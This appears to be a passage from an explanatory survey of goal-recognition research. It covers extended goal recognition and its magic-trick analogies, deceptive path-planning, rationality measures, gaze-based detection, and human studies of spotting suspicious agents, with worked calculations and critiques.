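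Real observers do think of goals they had dropped or never considered. A particle filter can do this too if it adds new guesses, but the result depends on where those guesses come from. If the observer thinks of goals that suit the latest action and does not check them against earlier actions, later evidence counts for more than early evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' two-word model avoids this by checking new words against all the moves so far. It can still miss the right word if the visible letters do not suggest it, which may be one reason people kept "atom" and "custom" on their lists for so long.

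## What is extended goal recognition, and why does its observer hold on to a first guess?

An observer can also hold on to a first guess while keeping every other goal on the list. In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) built a model that predicts when this will happen. They had deceivers in mind, because an agent planning a deception needs to know what its target will believe, and human targets overlook events, forget them and favour what they already think. In a companion paper on stage magic with the same main title, Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021) tie each part of the model to a conjuring trick. They point out that magicians can fool one audience after another with the same routine while knowing nothing about the spectators, so the mistakes people make must be predictable.

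Both papers modify the simpler cost-based rule to reproduce human errors. In the magic paper, Masters and colleagues say their model is, if anything, less likely than others to find the true goal.

### Each posterior becomes the next prior

Most recognition programs give every goal the same prior and never change it. Masters and colleagues accept this if the observer treats a sequence of actions as a single piece of behaviour. But they argue that when observations arrive one at a time, the probabilities from one step should become the priors for the next.

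Masters and colleagues tried this on Ramírez and Geffner's "Noisy Walk", in which the agent takes a roundabout path to a goal called g5. They kept β at 1 throughout. With fixed priors, the probabilities follow the agent's latest position. With updated priors and no other change, a different goal, g4, still has a higher probability than g5 after the agent has reached g5. They say this breaks the limits that the radius of maximum probability and worst-case distinctiveness seemed to set, though both limits still hold for the standard model.

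In the magic paper, the corresponding trick is the vanishing ball. A magician twice throws a ball into the air and catches it, then only pretends to throw it a third time. Most people report seeing the ball leave the magician's hand on the pretend throw, because the first two throws gave them a strong prior for another.

### Why early moves count for more

Ordinary Bayesian updating after each observation should not favour early evidence. The model does favour it, because of the factor by which it multiplies the prior. The derivation below is not in either paper, but it uses only their published update rule, with β held constant and no forgetting.

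Write Dₜ(g) for the cost difference of goal g after t observations. The rule is then

Pₜ(g) ∝ exp(−β Dₜ(g)) × Pₜ₋₁(g).

Replacing Pₜ₋₁ with its own formula, and so on back to the original prior P₀, gives

Pₜ(g) ∝ exp(−β [D₁(g) + D₂(g) + … + Dₜ(g)]) × P₀(g).

Each of these cost differences covers the whole history up to that point. Let dₖ(g) be the cost that move k wastes if the agent is heading for g. Then D₁ = d₁, D₂ = d₁ + d₂, and so on, so the sum in brackets is

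t·d₁ + (t − 1)·d₂ + … + 1·dₜ.

The first of t moves counts t times and the last counts once.

The remedy is to multiply the prior only by exp(−β dₜ(g)), which covers the newest move. The exponents then add up to Dₜ(g), so the result is the same as weighing the whole path once against the original prior. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses this ordinary kind of update, multiplying the weight of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the latest action alone. Masters and colleagues cite Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's work as evidence that people update their priors as they watch. But inverse planning, the method in that work, also counts each step once, so it doesn't support counting a step again.

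On the small grid, suppose the agent goes up to (0,3), right to (8,3), then down to B at (8,2). The walk takes 12 steps, two more than necessary. The table compares the two kinds of update, with β = 1 and equal priors.

| Step | Agent at | Cost difference, A | Cost difference, B | P(A), evidence used once | P(A), evidence reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0,3) | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 7 | (4,3) | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
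| 8 | (5,3) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.99995 |
| 9 | (6,3) | 4 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.9997 |
| 10 | (7,3) | 6 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 11 | (8,3) | 8 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 12 | (8,2) | 10 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |

An observer who uses the evidence once favours B from step 9, while one who reuses it favours B only from step 11, when the agent is next to B.

Only one move counts against B, the third step up, which takes the agent one row too high. The next four moves suit both goals equally, but the probability of A still rises from 0.88 to 0.99995 because the observer weighs the third step again after each of them. Reusing evidence can also exaggerate the probability of B. By the end, the observer who reuses evidence is more certain of B than the other observer is.

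Masters and colleagues also wanted the agent's route to matter, and found it counter-intuitive that the single-position formula ignores it. Updating the priors makes the route count, but it can push the probabilities the wrong way. Suppose again that the agent passes through (4,2), climbs to (4,5), one move short of A, and then comes back down to (4,3). If the observer uses the evidence once, the odds on A fall from about 400 to 1 at (4,5) to about 7 to 1 at (4,3). If the observer reuses it, the odds rise from about 160,000 to 1 to about 66 million to 1 while the agent is walking away from A. This happens because the agent is still closer to A than to B at each step down, and the observer counts that as new evidence for A.

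### Confidence in place of a fixed β

In extended goal recognition, the rate parameter β changes after every observation and stands for the observer's confidence. Let ĝ be the goal that was most probable after the previous observation. If the agent has moved from oₜ₋₁ to oₜ, then

βₜ = exp( c(oₜ₋₁, ĝ) − c(oₜ, ĝ) − c(oₜ₋₁, oₜ) ),

where c(x, y) is the cost of the cheapest path from x to y. If the move lies on a cheapest path to the favourite, the remaining cost falls by exactly what the move cost. The exponent is then 0 and β is 1, its maximum. On the small grid, a step away from the favourite costs 1 and adds 1 to the remaining distance, so β is exp(−2), or 0.135.

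The same β applies to every goal, so a move that goes against the favourite makes the observer less responsive to all the evidence, including evidence for the goal the agent is now approaching. Masters and Sardina had earlier let β fall when an agent's behaviour looked irrational for every goal. In extended goal recognition, β falls even when the agent takes a perfectly efficient step towards a goal other than the favourite.

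Masters and colleagues illustrate confidence with a card trick called Triumph. The magician appears to shuffle face-up cards into face-down ones, then cuts the pack a few times so that the audience glimpses some cards facing each way. Magicians call these glimpses convincers, and they work best when they look accidental. When the magician spreads the pack, every card is face down except the one the spectator chose. The glimpses were a tiny, carefully chosen sample, but they agreed with what the audience already believed.

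Suppose the agent takes the same 12-step walk on the small grid, and the observer treats A as the favourite during the opening tie. The first seven steps lead towards A, so β stays at 1 and A's probability reaches 0.99995, as before. The last five steps lead away from A, so β drops to 0.135 and the observer gives the cost differences about a seventh of their earlier weight. When the agent is standing on B, the observer still gives A a probability of 0.999.

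In this version, each move is weighted by the sum of the β values from that move onwards. The third step, the only one that wasted effort for B, has a weight of 5.7, while the five steps away from A have a combined weight of 2.0. The definition does not specify which goal is the favourite during the opening tie, but the choice makes little difference here. If the observer had started with B as the favourite, A would still finish at 0.996.

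The number of observations matters more. Suppose the observer sees the agent only at (0,3), (8,3) and (8,2), the two corners and the end of the walk. The final probability of A is then 0.71 instead of 0.999. An observer who sees every step therefore becomes more certain of the wrong goal than one who sees only three positions on the same walk. An observer who used each piece of evidence once, with β fixed at 1, would reach the same answer in both cases.

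β also depends on the units of cost. If each step costs 2 instead of 1, β after a step away from the favourite is 0.018 instead of 0.135. A designer can rescale a fixed β to compensate, but the confidence formula has no parameter to adjust.

### The zigzag

The main worked example in the deception paper uses both changes (updated priors and the confidence rule). An agent on an 11-by-11 grid zigzags between g3 and g1, then goes to its true goal, g2. Masters and colleagues calculated the probabilities at seven points along the way and again on arrival. For the standard model they kept the priors equal and β at 0.1.

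| Agent at | Standard model, g2 | Standard model, g3 | β in the extended model | Extended model, g2 | Extended model, g3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| o2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.0004 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| o3 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| o4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| o5 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| o6 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
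| o7 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| g2 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.955 |

The standard model's top-ranked goal changes with nearly every turn, but from the sixth observation onwards it is g2. The extended model ends by giving g3 a probability of 0.955, although the agent is standing on g2. Masters and colleagues define an agent's behaviour as deceptive as long as some other goal is at least as probable as the real one, so this agent's behaviour is still deceptive after it has arrived.

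In the published figures, the observer weights the evidence unevenly. At o5, the cost differences favour g3 over g2 by about 2.5 units. The agent is behaving as the observer expects, so β is 1 and the odds on g3 against g2 rise twelvefold. When the agent arrives, the cost differences favour g2 by about 5.2 units, roughly twice as much, but β is now 0.008, so the odds shift towards g2 by only 4 per cent.

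In this example, reusing the evidence only delays the right answer, while the confidence rule prevents the observer from reaching it. Updating the priors while β stays at 0.1 is equivalent to multiplying the standard model's probabilities for each goal across all eight rows and rescaling the products to add up to 1. On arrival, g2 would have 0.53 and g3 would have 0.43. A different constant β would change these numbers but not their order. In the noisy walk, where β never changes, reuse alone keeps the wrong goal most probable.

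### Noticing one event at a time

Standard recognisers assume that the observer takes in everything visible at a given moment. Masters and colleagues point out that a conjuring trick always involves at least two things at once, the effect that the audience is supposed to see and the method that produces it. In extended goal recognition, each time-step therefore has a set of visible events, Oₜ, and the observer notices only one of them. It is the event with the largest value of

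CM(o) × rel(o).

CM is comparative magnitude, a measure of how much an event stands out from the others at that moment:

CM(o) = mag(o) / (1 + Σ mag(o′)),

where the sum runs over all the events in Oₜ. An explosion has a greater magnitude than a firework, and a firework has a greater magnitude than a cough. The magic paper leaves out the 1 in the denominator, but this doesn't affect which event wins, because the denominator is the same for all of them. A deceiver can make an event more or less striking by some factor, at the price of multiplying its cost by that factor.

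Magnitude explains a routine in which Penn and Teller perform the cups-and-balls trick with transparent cups. Penn juggles three small balls, tells the audience this is misdirection, and lifts the middle cup to reveal a baseball. Nobody has noticed the baseball arrive, although nothing was hiding it.

Relevance measures how well an event fits what the observer remembers:

rel(o) = the largest value, over all goals g, of c(s, g) / c(s, O·o, g).

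Here s is the first state that the observer remembers, and O·o is the remembered sequence with the new event added. Relevance is 1 if the extended sequence still lies on an optimal plan for some candidate goal, and it falls as the sequence becomes less efficient. Suppose the agent has taken a shortest route to (4,3) and the observer remembers all of it. Two figures then appear at once, one at (4,4) and one at (5,3). The first scores 10/10, because the agent could still reach A in ten moves in total. The second scores 10/12, because reaching any goal through (5,3) takes at least twelve. If the two are equally striking, the observer notices the figure at (4,4).

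This observer is less partisan than the one in Rabin and Schrag's model, who sometimes misreads signals that contradict the current belief. An event can be fully relevant because it fits a goal the observer considers unlikely. Bias comes from the remembered sequence, because each event the observer notices affects which later events seem relevant.

Masters and colleagues show how a deceiver could exploit this. An agent that wants to reach g2 unnoticed takes an indirect path and arranges for a decoy to follow an efficient path to g3. The observer can see both at each step. The decoy's relevance is always 1, while the agent's is 0.80 at the first step and 0.60 at the second. If their magnitudes are equal, the observer notices the decoy every time and after three steps gives g3 a probability of 0.99. To draw attention at the second step, the agent would need about 1.7 times the decoy's magnitude.

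The magic paper illustrates relevance with the Princess card trick. A spectator memorises one of five cards. The magician takes one card away and shows four cards, and the spectator's card is missing. The magician has changed all the other cards too, but the spectator doesn't notice because they were told to remember one card and paid no attention to the rest.

Whether an action looks relevant depends on the observer's list of candidate goals. If the agent's real goal is not on the list, the actions that lead to it will usually look irrelevant, and the observer is likely to overlook them. Masters and colleagues suggest this is one reason magicians rarely repeat a trick or announce how it will end.

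### What the observer forgets

Remembered events also fade. At each later step, the model multiplies an event's magnitude by a decay factor δ, which is less than 1, and drops the event once its magnitude falls below a threshold. If δ is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.2, an event with a magnitude of 1 lasts seven steps, and one with a magnitude of 10 lasts seventeen. In the magic paper, the model also multiplies δ by the event's relevance, so less relevant events fade faster. With a relevance of 10/12, the event with a magnitude of 1 would last only three steps.

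Masters and colleagues base this addition on what magicians call a ruse, an innocent reason for an action that has another purpose. In the bullet-catch trick, the magician handles a cardboard sleeve, some pens and a wine glass, each for an obvious reason. The audience forgets each object once its task is done. The researchers wanted the model to drop all the actions that served a completed sub-goal, but their framework has no sub-goals, so they used faster decay instead.

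A cost difference compares the agent's path with the lowest-cost path from where the agent began. If the observer has forgotten that starting point, the model uses the first remembered state instead. Any observation could become that state, so each must include enough information to calculate costs from it, such as the agent's position or remaining money. In one of Masters and colleagues' examples, an observer who remembers the agent's full path expects it to go to g2, while one who remembers only the last part expects g3.

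Magicians call this kind of confusion time or space displacement. In a trick called Do As I Do, the magician and a spectator each choose a card, then shuffle, cut and swap two packs many times. The spectator forgets which pack their card came from, and without knowing that, they can't work out how the trick was done.

In this model, a false belief can survive after the observer forgets the evidence for it, because the previous posterior already contains the effect of that evidence. In the 12-step walk with the confidence rule, if the observer forgets everything that happened before when the agent reaches (4,3), every move it remembers from then on favours B. A still has a probability of 0.997 when the agent arrives at B.

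Forgetting reduces the repeated counting, since a move counts once for each step it stays in memory, and a perfect memory maximizes it. An observer with a constant β who remembered only the latest move would count every move once and arrive at the ordinary Bayesian answer. With the confidence rule added, this observer would still prefer A at the end of the walk, but with a probability of 0.66 instead of 0.999.

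### MindTrails

The magic paper brings these parts together in MindTrails, a two-player game. *The Role of Environments in Affording Deceptive Behaviour* (Smith, Kirley and colleagues, 2021) credits the game to Ruilin Liu and Peta Masters. The board is a grid with several fixed points called anchors. One player uses two shuttles to bring coloured tokens onto the grid and tries to join any two anchors with a trail of red ones. The other player tries to work out which two anchors, and blocks squares along the way. Tokens show their colour while a shuttle is carrying them but lie face down on the board. If an empty shuttle later passes over a token, the token briefly shows its colour again.

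The first player has many ways to deceive. They can put red tokens near the wrong anchors, deliver two tokens at once, or send an empty shuttle over the false trail so that it seems to reveal the red tokens by accident.

Masters and colleagues calculated probabilities for the six shortest trails after each of the first two turns. The true trail joins A1 and A4.

| Trail | Turn 1, standard | Turn 1, extended | Turn 2, standard | Turn 2, extended |
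|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1–A4 (true) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| A2–A5 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| A4–A5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| A1–A5 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| A3–A5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| A2–A3 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The standard model finds the true trail on the second turn, by a small margin. The extended model ranks the false trail from A2 to A5 highest on both turns.

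The standard model was given the colour and position of every token. For the extended model, the researchers restricted the observations in line with their lessons from magic, and treated any token the observer had missed or forgotten as possibly red. Those restrictions seem to explain most of the difference between the models' results. Dividing the turn 2 figures by the turn 1 figures removes the effect of the updated priors, and the false trail still leads, with about 0.23 against 0.18 for the true one. Updating the priors raises the 0.23 to 0.30. The table illustrates how the parts fit together, but nobody played the games behind it, so it is not evidence about what a human player would believe.

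### How much support does the model have?

Masters and colleagues state in the magic paper that they had not yet run a formal experiment, and the deception paper relies on worked examples like the zigzag. Their case rests on the psychology behind the model. Confirmation bias, limited attention and forgetting are well documented, but Masters and colleagues acknowledge that researchers agree less about how to calculate the effects. They represented each principle as closely as they could while changing the standard model as little as possible. That is a sensible way to build a first version, but it gives no particular reason to believe that confidence follows an exponential of wasted cost, or that people multiply magnitude by relevance.

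The magic paper also cites performances as nightly proof of the underlying principles. A successful trick shows that the audience reached a false belief, but not how probable each alternative seemed to them along the way, which is what the equations predict. Magicians' explanations also need checking. Wincza and Kuhn note in *Challenging Magicians' Intuitive Insights* that most of magicians' assumptions about how spectators experience tricks have never been tested empirically.

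Masters and colleagues also suggest that their model helps explain why conspiracy theories survive contrary evidence. Their model does produce beliefs that persist in this way, but Rabin and Schrag's does too, through a different mechanism, so we can't tell from persistence alone which model describes people better.

Earlier experiments give the extended model mixed support. The deception paper cites Vered and colleagues' finding that people commit to a goal too soon, and suggests that updated priors may be the reason, though little published evidence supports that finding. In Baker and colleagues' maze experiment, people abandoned goal A as soon as the dot turned towards B, whereas the extended model would often have predicted that they stay with A. Experiments on the order of evidence also fit the model poorly, because many people who judge step by step give more weight to what they saw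 last. Sarnoff's participants seemed to rejudge the whole series after each signal, which resembles the model's reuse of old observations, but a contrary signal changed the judgments of the order-sensitive participants most when it came last.

The closest later studies did not test extended goal recognition. Zhang and colleagues did not include it among the models in their Sokoban study, and their participants saw only one informative move per problem. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues asked 30 people to watch agents for suspicious behaviour, but they designed that behaviour with the standard model, without updated priors. *Towards a framework for detecting deceptive contextual and behavioural signals* (2025) uses the idea in a proposal for an AI system that could detect deception because it could itself be deceived. The magic paper abbreviates extended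 goal recognition to "XGR", but results for "XGR" may concern a different model, because *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* uses the same name for a model that explains a recogniser's conclusions to people.

An experiment could test the extended model. Researchers could show two groups the same walk on the small grid, with one group seeing every step and the other only the corners and the end. If people used each piece of evidence once, both groups should finish equally sure that the goal is B. Under the extended model, both should still believe it is A, and the group that saw every step should be more certain.

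## How well can an observer recognise an agent that hides its goal?

An agent can hide its goal even from an observer with a perfect memory and no biases, because early moves often fit several goals. In adversarial recognition, the agent may choose such moves deliberately. The observer then needs to know how long the agent can keep its goal hidden this way, and whether anything will reveal the goal sooner.

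### What counts as deception

Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, define deception by the observer's probabilities. A step is deceptive if some other goal G is at least as probable as the real one:

P(real goal | O) ≤ P(G | O).

A step is truthful if the observer finds the agent's real goal more probable than every other goal. If another goal is more probable than the real one, the agent is "showing the false", and the difference between the two probabilities measures how much. "Hiding the real" includes these cases and also ties, where another goal is as probable as the real one. The entropy of the goal probabilities measures it, and is highest when all goals are equally likely.

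A step is deceptive if it leaves the observer giving a wrong goal the highest probability, and it is more ambiguous the closer the goals' probabilities are. Suppose the agent on the grid is heading for B. If the observer gives A a probability of 0.88 and B 0.12, the step is deceptive but not very ambiguous, with an entropy of 0.53 bits compared with 1 bit for a tie. If the observer gives B 0.55 and A 0.45, the step is truthful but almost as ambiguous as a tie.

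The earlier 12-step walk to B goes up to (0,3), right to (8,3) and down to (8,2). An observer who uses each piece of evidence once rates the goals equally likely for the first two steps, favours A for the next five, rates them equally likely again at (5,3), and favours B from then on, so eight of the 12 steps are deceptive.

The definition doesn't depend on intention, so an agent that takes a shortest route to B through (4,2) is deceptive for its first six steps even if it isn't trying to be. Masters and Sardina also tested ordinary shortest paths on game maps with four candidate goals. Of these paths, 78 per cent were deceptive one tenth of the way to the real goal's radius of maximum probability, and 12 per cent were still deceptive just short of it. An observer who recognises a goal late therefore can't conclude that the agent was hiding it.

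### Why concealment has to end near the goal

Inside a goal's radius, the standard model always ranks that goal first. A step is deceptive when the model does not rank the real goal first. B's radius is 4, so no path on this grid can deceive the standard observer fewer than four moves from B. The last deceptive step in the 12-step walk, at (5,3), is exactly four moves from B.

Masters and Sardina measure an agent's progress as the cost from the start to the goal minus the cost that remains. At (5,3) this is 10 − 4 = 6. An agent can postpone recognition by circling the map, but it can't get closer than four moves from B before the observer permanently ranks B first. The observer therefore gets at least four moves' warning, which may be too few if guards need five to protect B.

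The guarantee assumes that the observer starts with equal priors, includes the real goal among the candidates, knows the true costs and sees where the agent is. It would no longer hold if, for example, a broken camera missed the last four moves. Masters and Sardina also assume one extra observation at the end, showing that the agent has stayed at its goal, because otherwise the observer couldn't tell whether the agent had arrived or was passing through. The observer must also follow the standard model, since the fallible observer of extended goal recognition can keep believing that the goal is A while the agent is standing on B.

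Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the ranking. For example, with β at 0.1, an observer who sees the agent at (6,3), three moves from B, gives B a probability of only 0.55.

### When the behaviour fits no goal

An observer can detect some agents earlier because they take a path that makes little sense for any goal. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) gives the example of a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is useful for one of these dishes and wasted effort for the other two. Heating the oven is wasted effort for all three, so the observer can call it irrational without knowing the goal. The observer can also do this if the cook gets out a frying pan, peels potatoes and then opens a can of soup.

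The standard model handles such behaviour badly. In one example with three goals, an agent walks efficiently towards goal g1, then repeatedly loops back to the same spot. With β at 0.1, the 2010 likelihood gives g1 a higher probability after every loop. Masters and Sardina prove that this happens whenever an agent wastes the same extra effort for every goal. The cause is the 1 in the denominator of the likelihood, which can be written as 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)). It narrows the gap between goals when cost differences are small but has little effect when they are large. As the wasted effort grows, Vered and Kaminka's ratio instead increasingly favours whichever goal was furthest from the start.

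Masters and Sardina drop the 1, which leaves the plainer rule, and let β depend on how rational the agent has been. Their rationality measure is

RM = the largest value, over all goals G, of c(start, G) / c(start, O, G),

where c(start, O, G) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes the observations. This is Vered and Kaminka's score for the goal that makes the best sense of the path. The measure is 1 if the behaviour is efficient for at least one goal, and it falls as the behaviour becomes wasteful for all of them. Then

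β = RM^γ,

where γ is a positive number that sets how quickly the observer loses confidence. The table shows the looping agent with γ = 2.

| Visit to the same spot | P(g1), 2010 likelihood, β = 0.1 | Adjusted β | P(g1), adjusted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 0.34 |

By the tenth visit, the adjusted model assigns nearly equal probabilities to the three goals. Masters and Sardina suggest that a system could treat this loss of confidence as a sign of possible deception, or arrange closer surveillance the next time it sees the agent. A later journal version, *Expecting the unexpected*, adds that with this approach, the single-position formula for path-planning returns the same probabilities as the full calculation. The earlier proof showed only that the two methods rank the goals in the same order.

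The adjustment never changes the order of the goals, so it can't reveal a hidden goal. It can also come too late. In the 12-step walk to B, the first seven steps are perfectly efficient for A, so the measure stays at 1 as long as the observer wrongly favours A. It drops at (5,3), where the shortest walk to either goal, counting steps already taken, becomes 12 steps instead of 10. It then stays at 10/12, or 0.83, until the agent reaches B. With γ = 2, β becomes 0.69. At the next step, where B takes the lead, the observer gives B a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.88, so the adjustment has weakened a correct belief.

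The measure also can't recover once it has fallen. The cost of a plan that includes everything the agent has done can only stay the same or rise, so an agent that wandered early on remains suspect however directly it walks afterwards. Masters and Sardina leave the problem of restoring confidence to future work. A low value may simply mean that the observer is using the wrong costs, as with the traveller who can't manage stairs.

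How much the measure helps depends on how people deceive. Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson asked people to draw paths that would deceive an imaginary observer (*Recognizing Deception in Trajectories*). The drawings tended to resemble one another, and the researchers could detect the deceptive intent in them. According to Masters and Sardina, people in this task typically chose very inefficient paths, which the measure would pick up. But *Towards deceptive intention*, a companion study by Jian, Matsuka and colleagues (2006), found that most of its 33 participants thought it more important to avoid looking suspicious than to deceive. People who act on that view may well stay closer to an efficient path.

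### Evidence beyond the path

Le, Singh and Miller (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, tested the rationality measure on people who were trying to deceive, and examined whether their gaze would reveal more about their goals than their moves did. In the first study, 30 people steered a vehicle through small grids with three to six possible destinations while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They played ten maps normally, ten while hiding their destination, and ten while hiding it and knowing that the system would use their gaze to guess it. The second study used recordings of 40 people playing Ticket to Ride, a board game about claiming railway routes between cities. Some of them knew that their opponent could see where they were looking, and tried to mislead that opponent.

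The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the real goal over the course of a game.

| Model | Grid, honest | Grid, deceptive moves | Grid, deceptive moves and gaze | Ticket to Ride, natural gaze | Ticket to Ride, deceptive gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Moves, with rationality measure | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
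| Gaze at face value | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Moves and gaze at face value | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Moves and gaze, adjusted for deception | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Deception worked well on the grid against the moves-only model, which gave the real destination an average probability of 0.35. An observer who ignored the evidence would have given it between 0.17 and 0.33, depending on the map. The rationality measure did not help in any of the five conditions. Le and colleagues explain that it makes the probabilities more even when behaviour looks irrational, but can't raise the probability of the real goal.

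The adjusted gaze model starts from the length of a normal fixation, the time the eyes rest on one point, which is about 300 milliseconds. If someone looks at a goal for longer than that, the model treats it as a possible decoy and shifts some of its weight to places nearby. The goal's "honesty degree" is 0.92 at 300 milliseconds, 0.5 at 350 and 0.08 at 400. As published, though, the formula adds up all the time a person has spent looking at a goal, so two ordinary glances would be enough to make the real goal look like a decoy. This may be why the adjusted model, used without the moves, did much worse than plain gaze when people were honest, at 0.43 against 0.62.

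On the grid, adding adjusted gaze to the moves made no reliable difference to accuracy when both were deceptive, but the combined model converged on the right destination earlier in all three conditions. In Ticket to Ride, adding gaze greatly improved accuracy. Le and colleagues suggest that a player can remember one red square without looking at it, but has to look repeatedly at the relevant cities when planning routes across a map of North America. Gaze is therefore most useful when the agent needs to keep looking at its goal and the observer has a camera good enough to track where it looks.

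An observer can also learn from past encounters. Masters and Sardina's analysis of deceptive paths assumes an observer who does not expect deception, which they consider reasonable for a first meeting. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated 400 consecutive encounters on grids with five candidate goals. The observer, a small neural network, saw roughly the first half of each path, guessed the goal, and then learned the rest of the path and the true goal. By the end, it could identify the goals of agents with a fixed pattern of concealment early in the path. It did much worse against an agent that kept changing its behaviour in response to the observer's guesses. In a related test, pursuers who relied on those guesses caught every type of agent, including the adaptive one, more often as the observer gained experience. Both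 sides had unusually good feedback, since in real encounters they may never find out the agent's true goal or the observer's guess, respectively.

### People who expect danger

In their 2026 paper *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters and colleagues measured how well people spot concealment as they watch. Their 30 participants completed 430 valid trials in three settings. In a warehouse, robots could store boxes or steal them. In a hospital, robots could go to a charging point or sabotage an MRI scanner. In a delivery network, trucks and planes carried three chemicals that could make explosives if all three reached the same place. Participants could press "Suspicious" to alert security, and then "Stop" to halt the agent. They could also press "Safe", which ended the video.

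Deceptive agents made some other goal look at least as likely as the dangerous one, and ambiguous agents kept a dangerous goal and a safe one looking about equally likely. Loitering agents wandered near a dangerous goal. The remaining agents went straight to a dangerous goal or a safe one.

| Agent's behaviour | Flagged as suspicious | Stopped | Average steps before flag | Average distance from nearest dangerous goal at flag |
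|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 88.4% | 79.1% | 30.2 | 11.6 |
| Ambiguous | 84.7% | 74.1% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 81.6% | 22.3 | 14.6 |
| Direct, dangerous | 91.7% | 81.0% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Direct, safe | 23.0% | 12.6% | 13.6 | 13.8 |

Hiding the goal delayed detection more than it prevented it. Participants flagged deceptive agents almost as often as agents that went straight for a dangerous goal, but they did so after 30 steps instead of 16, when the deceptive agents were about three steps closer to the danger than the direct ones had been when flagged. Deceptive agents took longer paths, but the difference in timing remained when the researchers scaled it by the length of the plan. Participants waited about eight actions between pressing "Suspicious" and pressing "Stop" for loitering agents, compared with two or three for agents that went directly to a dangerous goal.

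These figures probably overstate how well people recognise concealment. Four of the five behaviours were dangerous, so someone who pressed "Suspicious" every time would have been right in about 80 per cent of trials. The instructions also warned participants that the agents knew someone might be watching, and that some robots might have been manipulated into theft or sabotage. Participants did discriminate, since they flagged only 23 per cent of the safe agents, but all the safe agents went efficiently to their goals, unlike innocent airport passengers, who wander about. The study therefore can't show whether people can tell concealment from harmless inefficiency, and the false-alarm rate among real passengers could be much higher. Participants were also much more likely to flag safe agents in the delivery network, where many things were going on at once, than elsewhere in the study.

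A flag also does not show that the participant had worked out the goal. Agents that went straight for a dangerous goal, without concealing it, received the most flags. People may have been reacting to seeing an agent approach danger as much as to any sign of concealment.

### One dangerous agent in a thousand

Outside an experiment, dangerous agents are rare, and that changes what a flag means. Suppose one agent in a thousand is dangerous, and observers flag 88 per cent of dangerous agents and 23 per cent of safe ones. Among 100,000 agents, 100 are dangerous and the observers flag 88 of them. They also flag 22,977 of the 99,900 safe agents. The probability that a flagged agent is dangerous is

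88 / (88 + 22,977) = 0.0038,

or about 0.4 per cent. In the experiment, where most agents were dangerous, about 94 per cent of flags were correct.

By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that an agent is dangerous by 0.88/0.23, or 3.8, whatever the prior odds. That is useful evidence, but not nearly enough to overcome odds of 999 to 1 against. Counting only the agents that participants went on to stop raises the share that are dangerous to only 0.6 per cent. For a flag to be right half the time, observers would have to flag fewer than one safe agent in 1,100 while still catching 88 per cent of the dangerous ones.

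People who knew that danger was rare would probably press the button less often, which would lower both rates. The calculation applies the experiment's rates, unadjusted, to a setting like an airport. There, a flag could justify checking the passenger again, but would hardly justify believing that they are dangerous.

### Weighing a goal by the harm it would do

An unlikely explanation may still deserve action if the possible harm is large. *Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2007) ranks each explanation by its expected harm to the observer, which is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. In the paper's example, an airport camera shows a passenger bending down, but not whether the passenger has a bag. With probability 0.6, the passenger is picking something up, which does the observer no harm. With probability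 0.4, the passenger is putting a bag down and may leave it behind, which has a harm of 10. The expected harms are 0 and 4, so the less likely explanation ranks first.

An earlier program for simulated air combat, by Tambe and Rosenbloom, always chose the most dangerous interpretation. If a turning aircraft might be either running away or firing a missile, the program assumed it was firing a missile, however unlikely that was. An observer that instead multiplies the harm of each possibility by its probability can ignore a disaster that is sufficiently improbable.

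Harm can also build up over time. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka simulated 100 drivers who swerved between two lanes and 100 who drove safely, with the wrong lane recorded in one observation in ten. Each lane change added to the harm expected from that driver. With the threshold for flagging a driver set at 50, their program caught all the dangerous drivers and cleared 99 per cent of the safe ones. The researchers chose that threshold using the same simulated drives, so it might work less well on new ones. Even with these error rates, if only one driver in a thousand were dangerous, just 9 per cent of flagged drivers would be dangerous.

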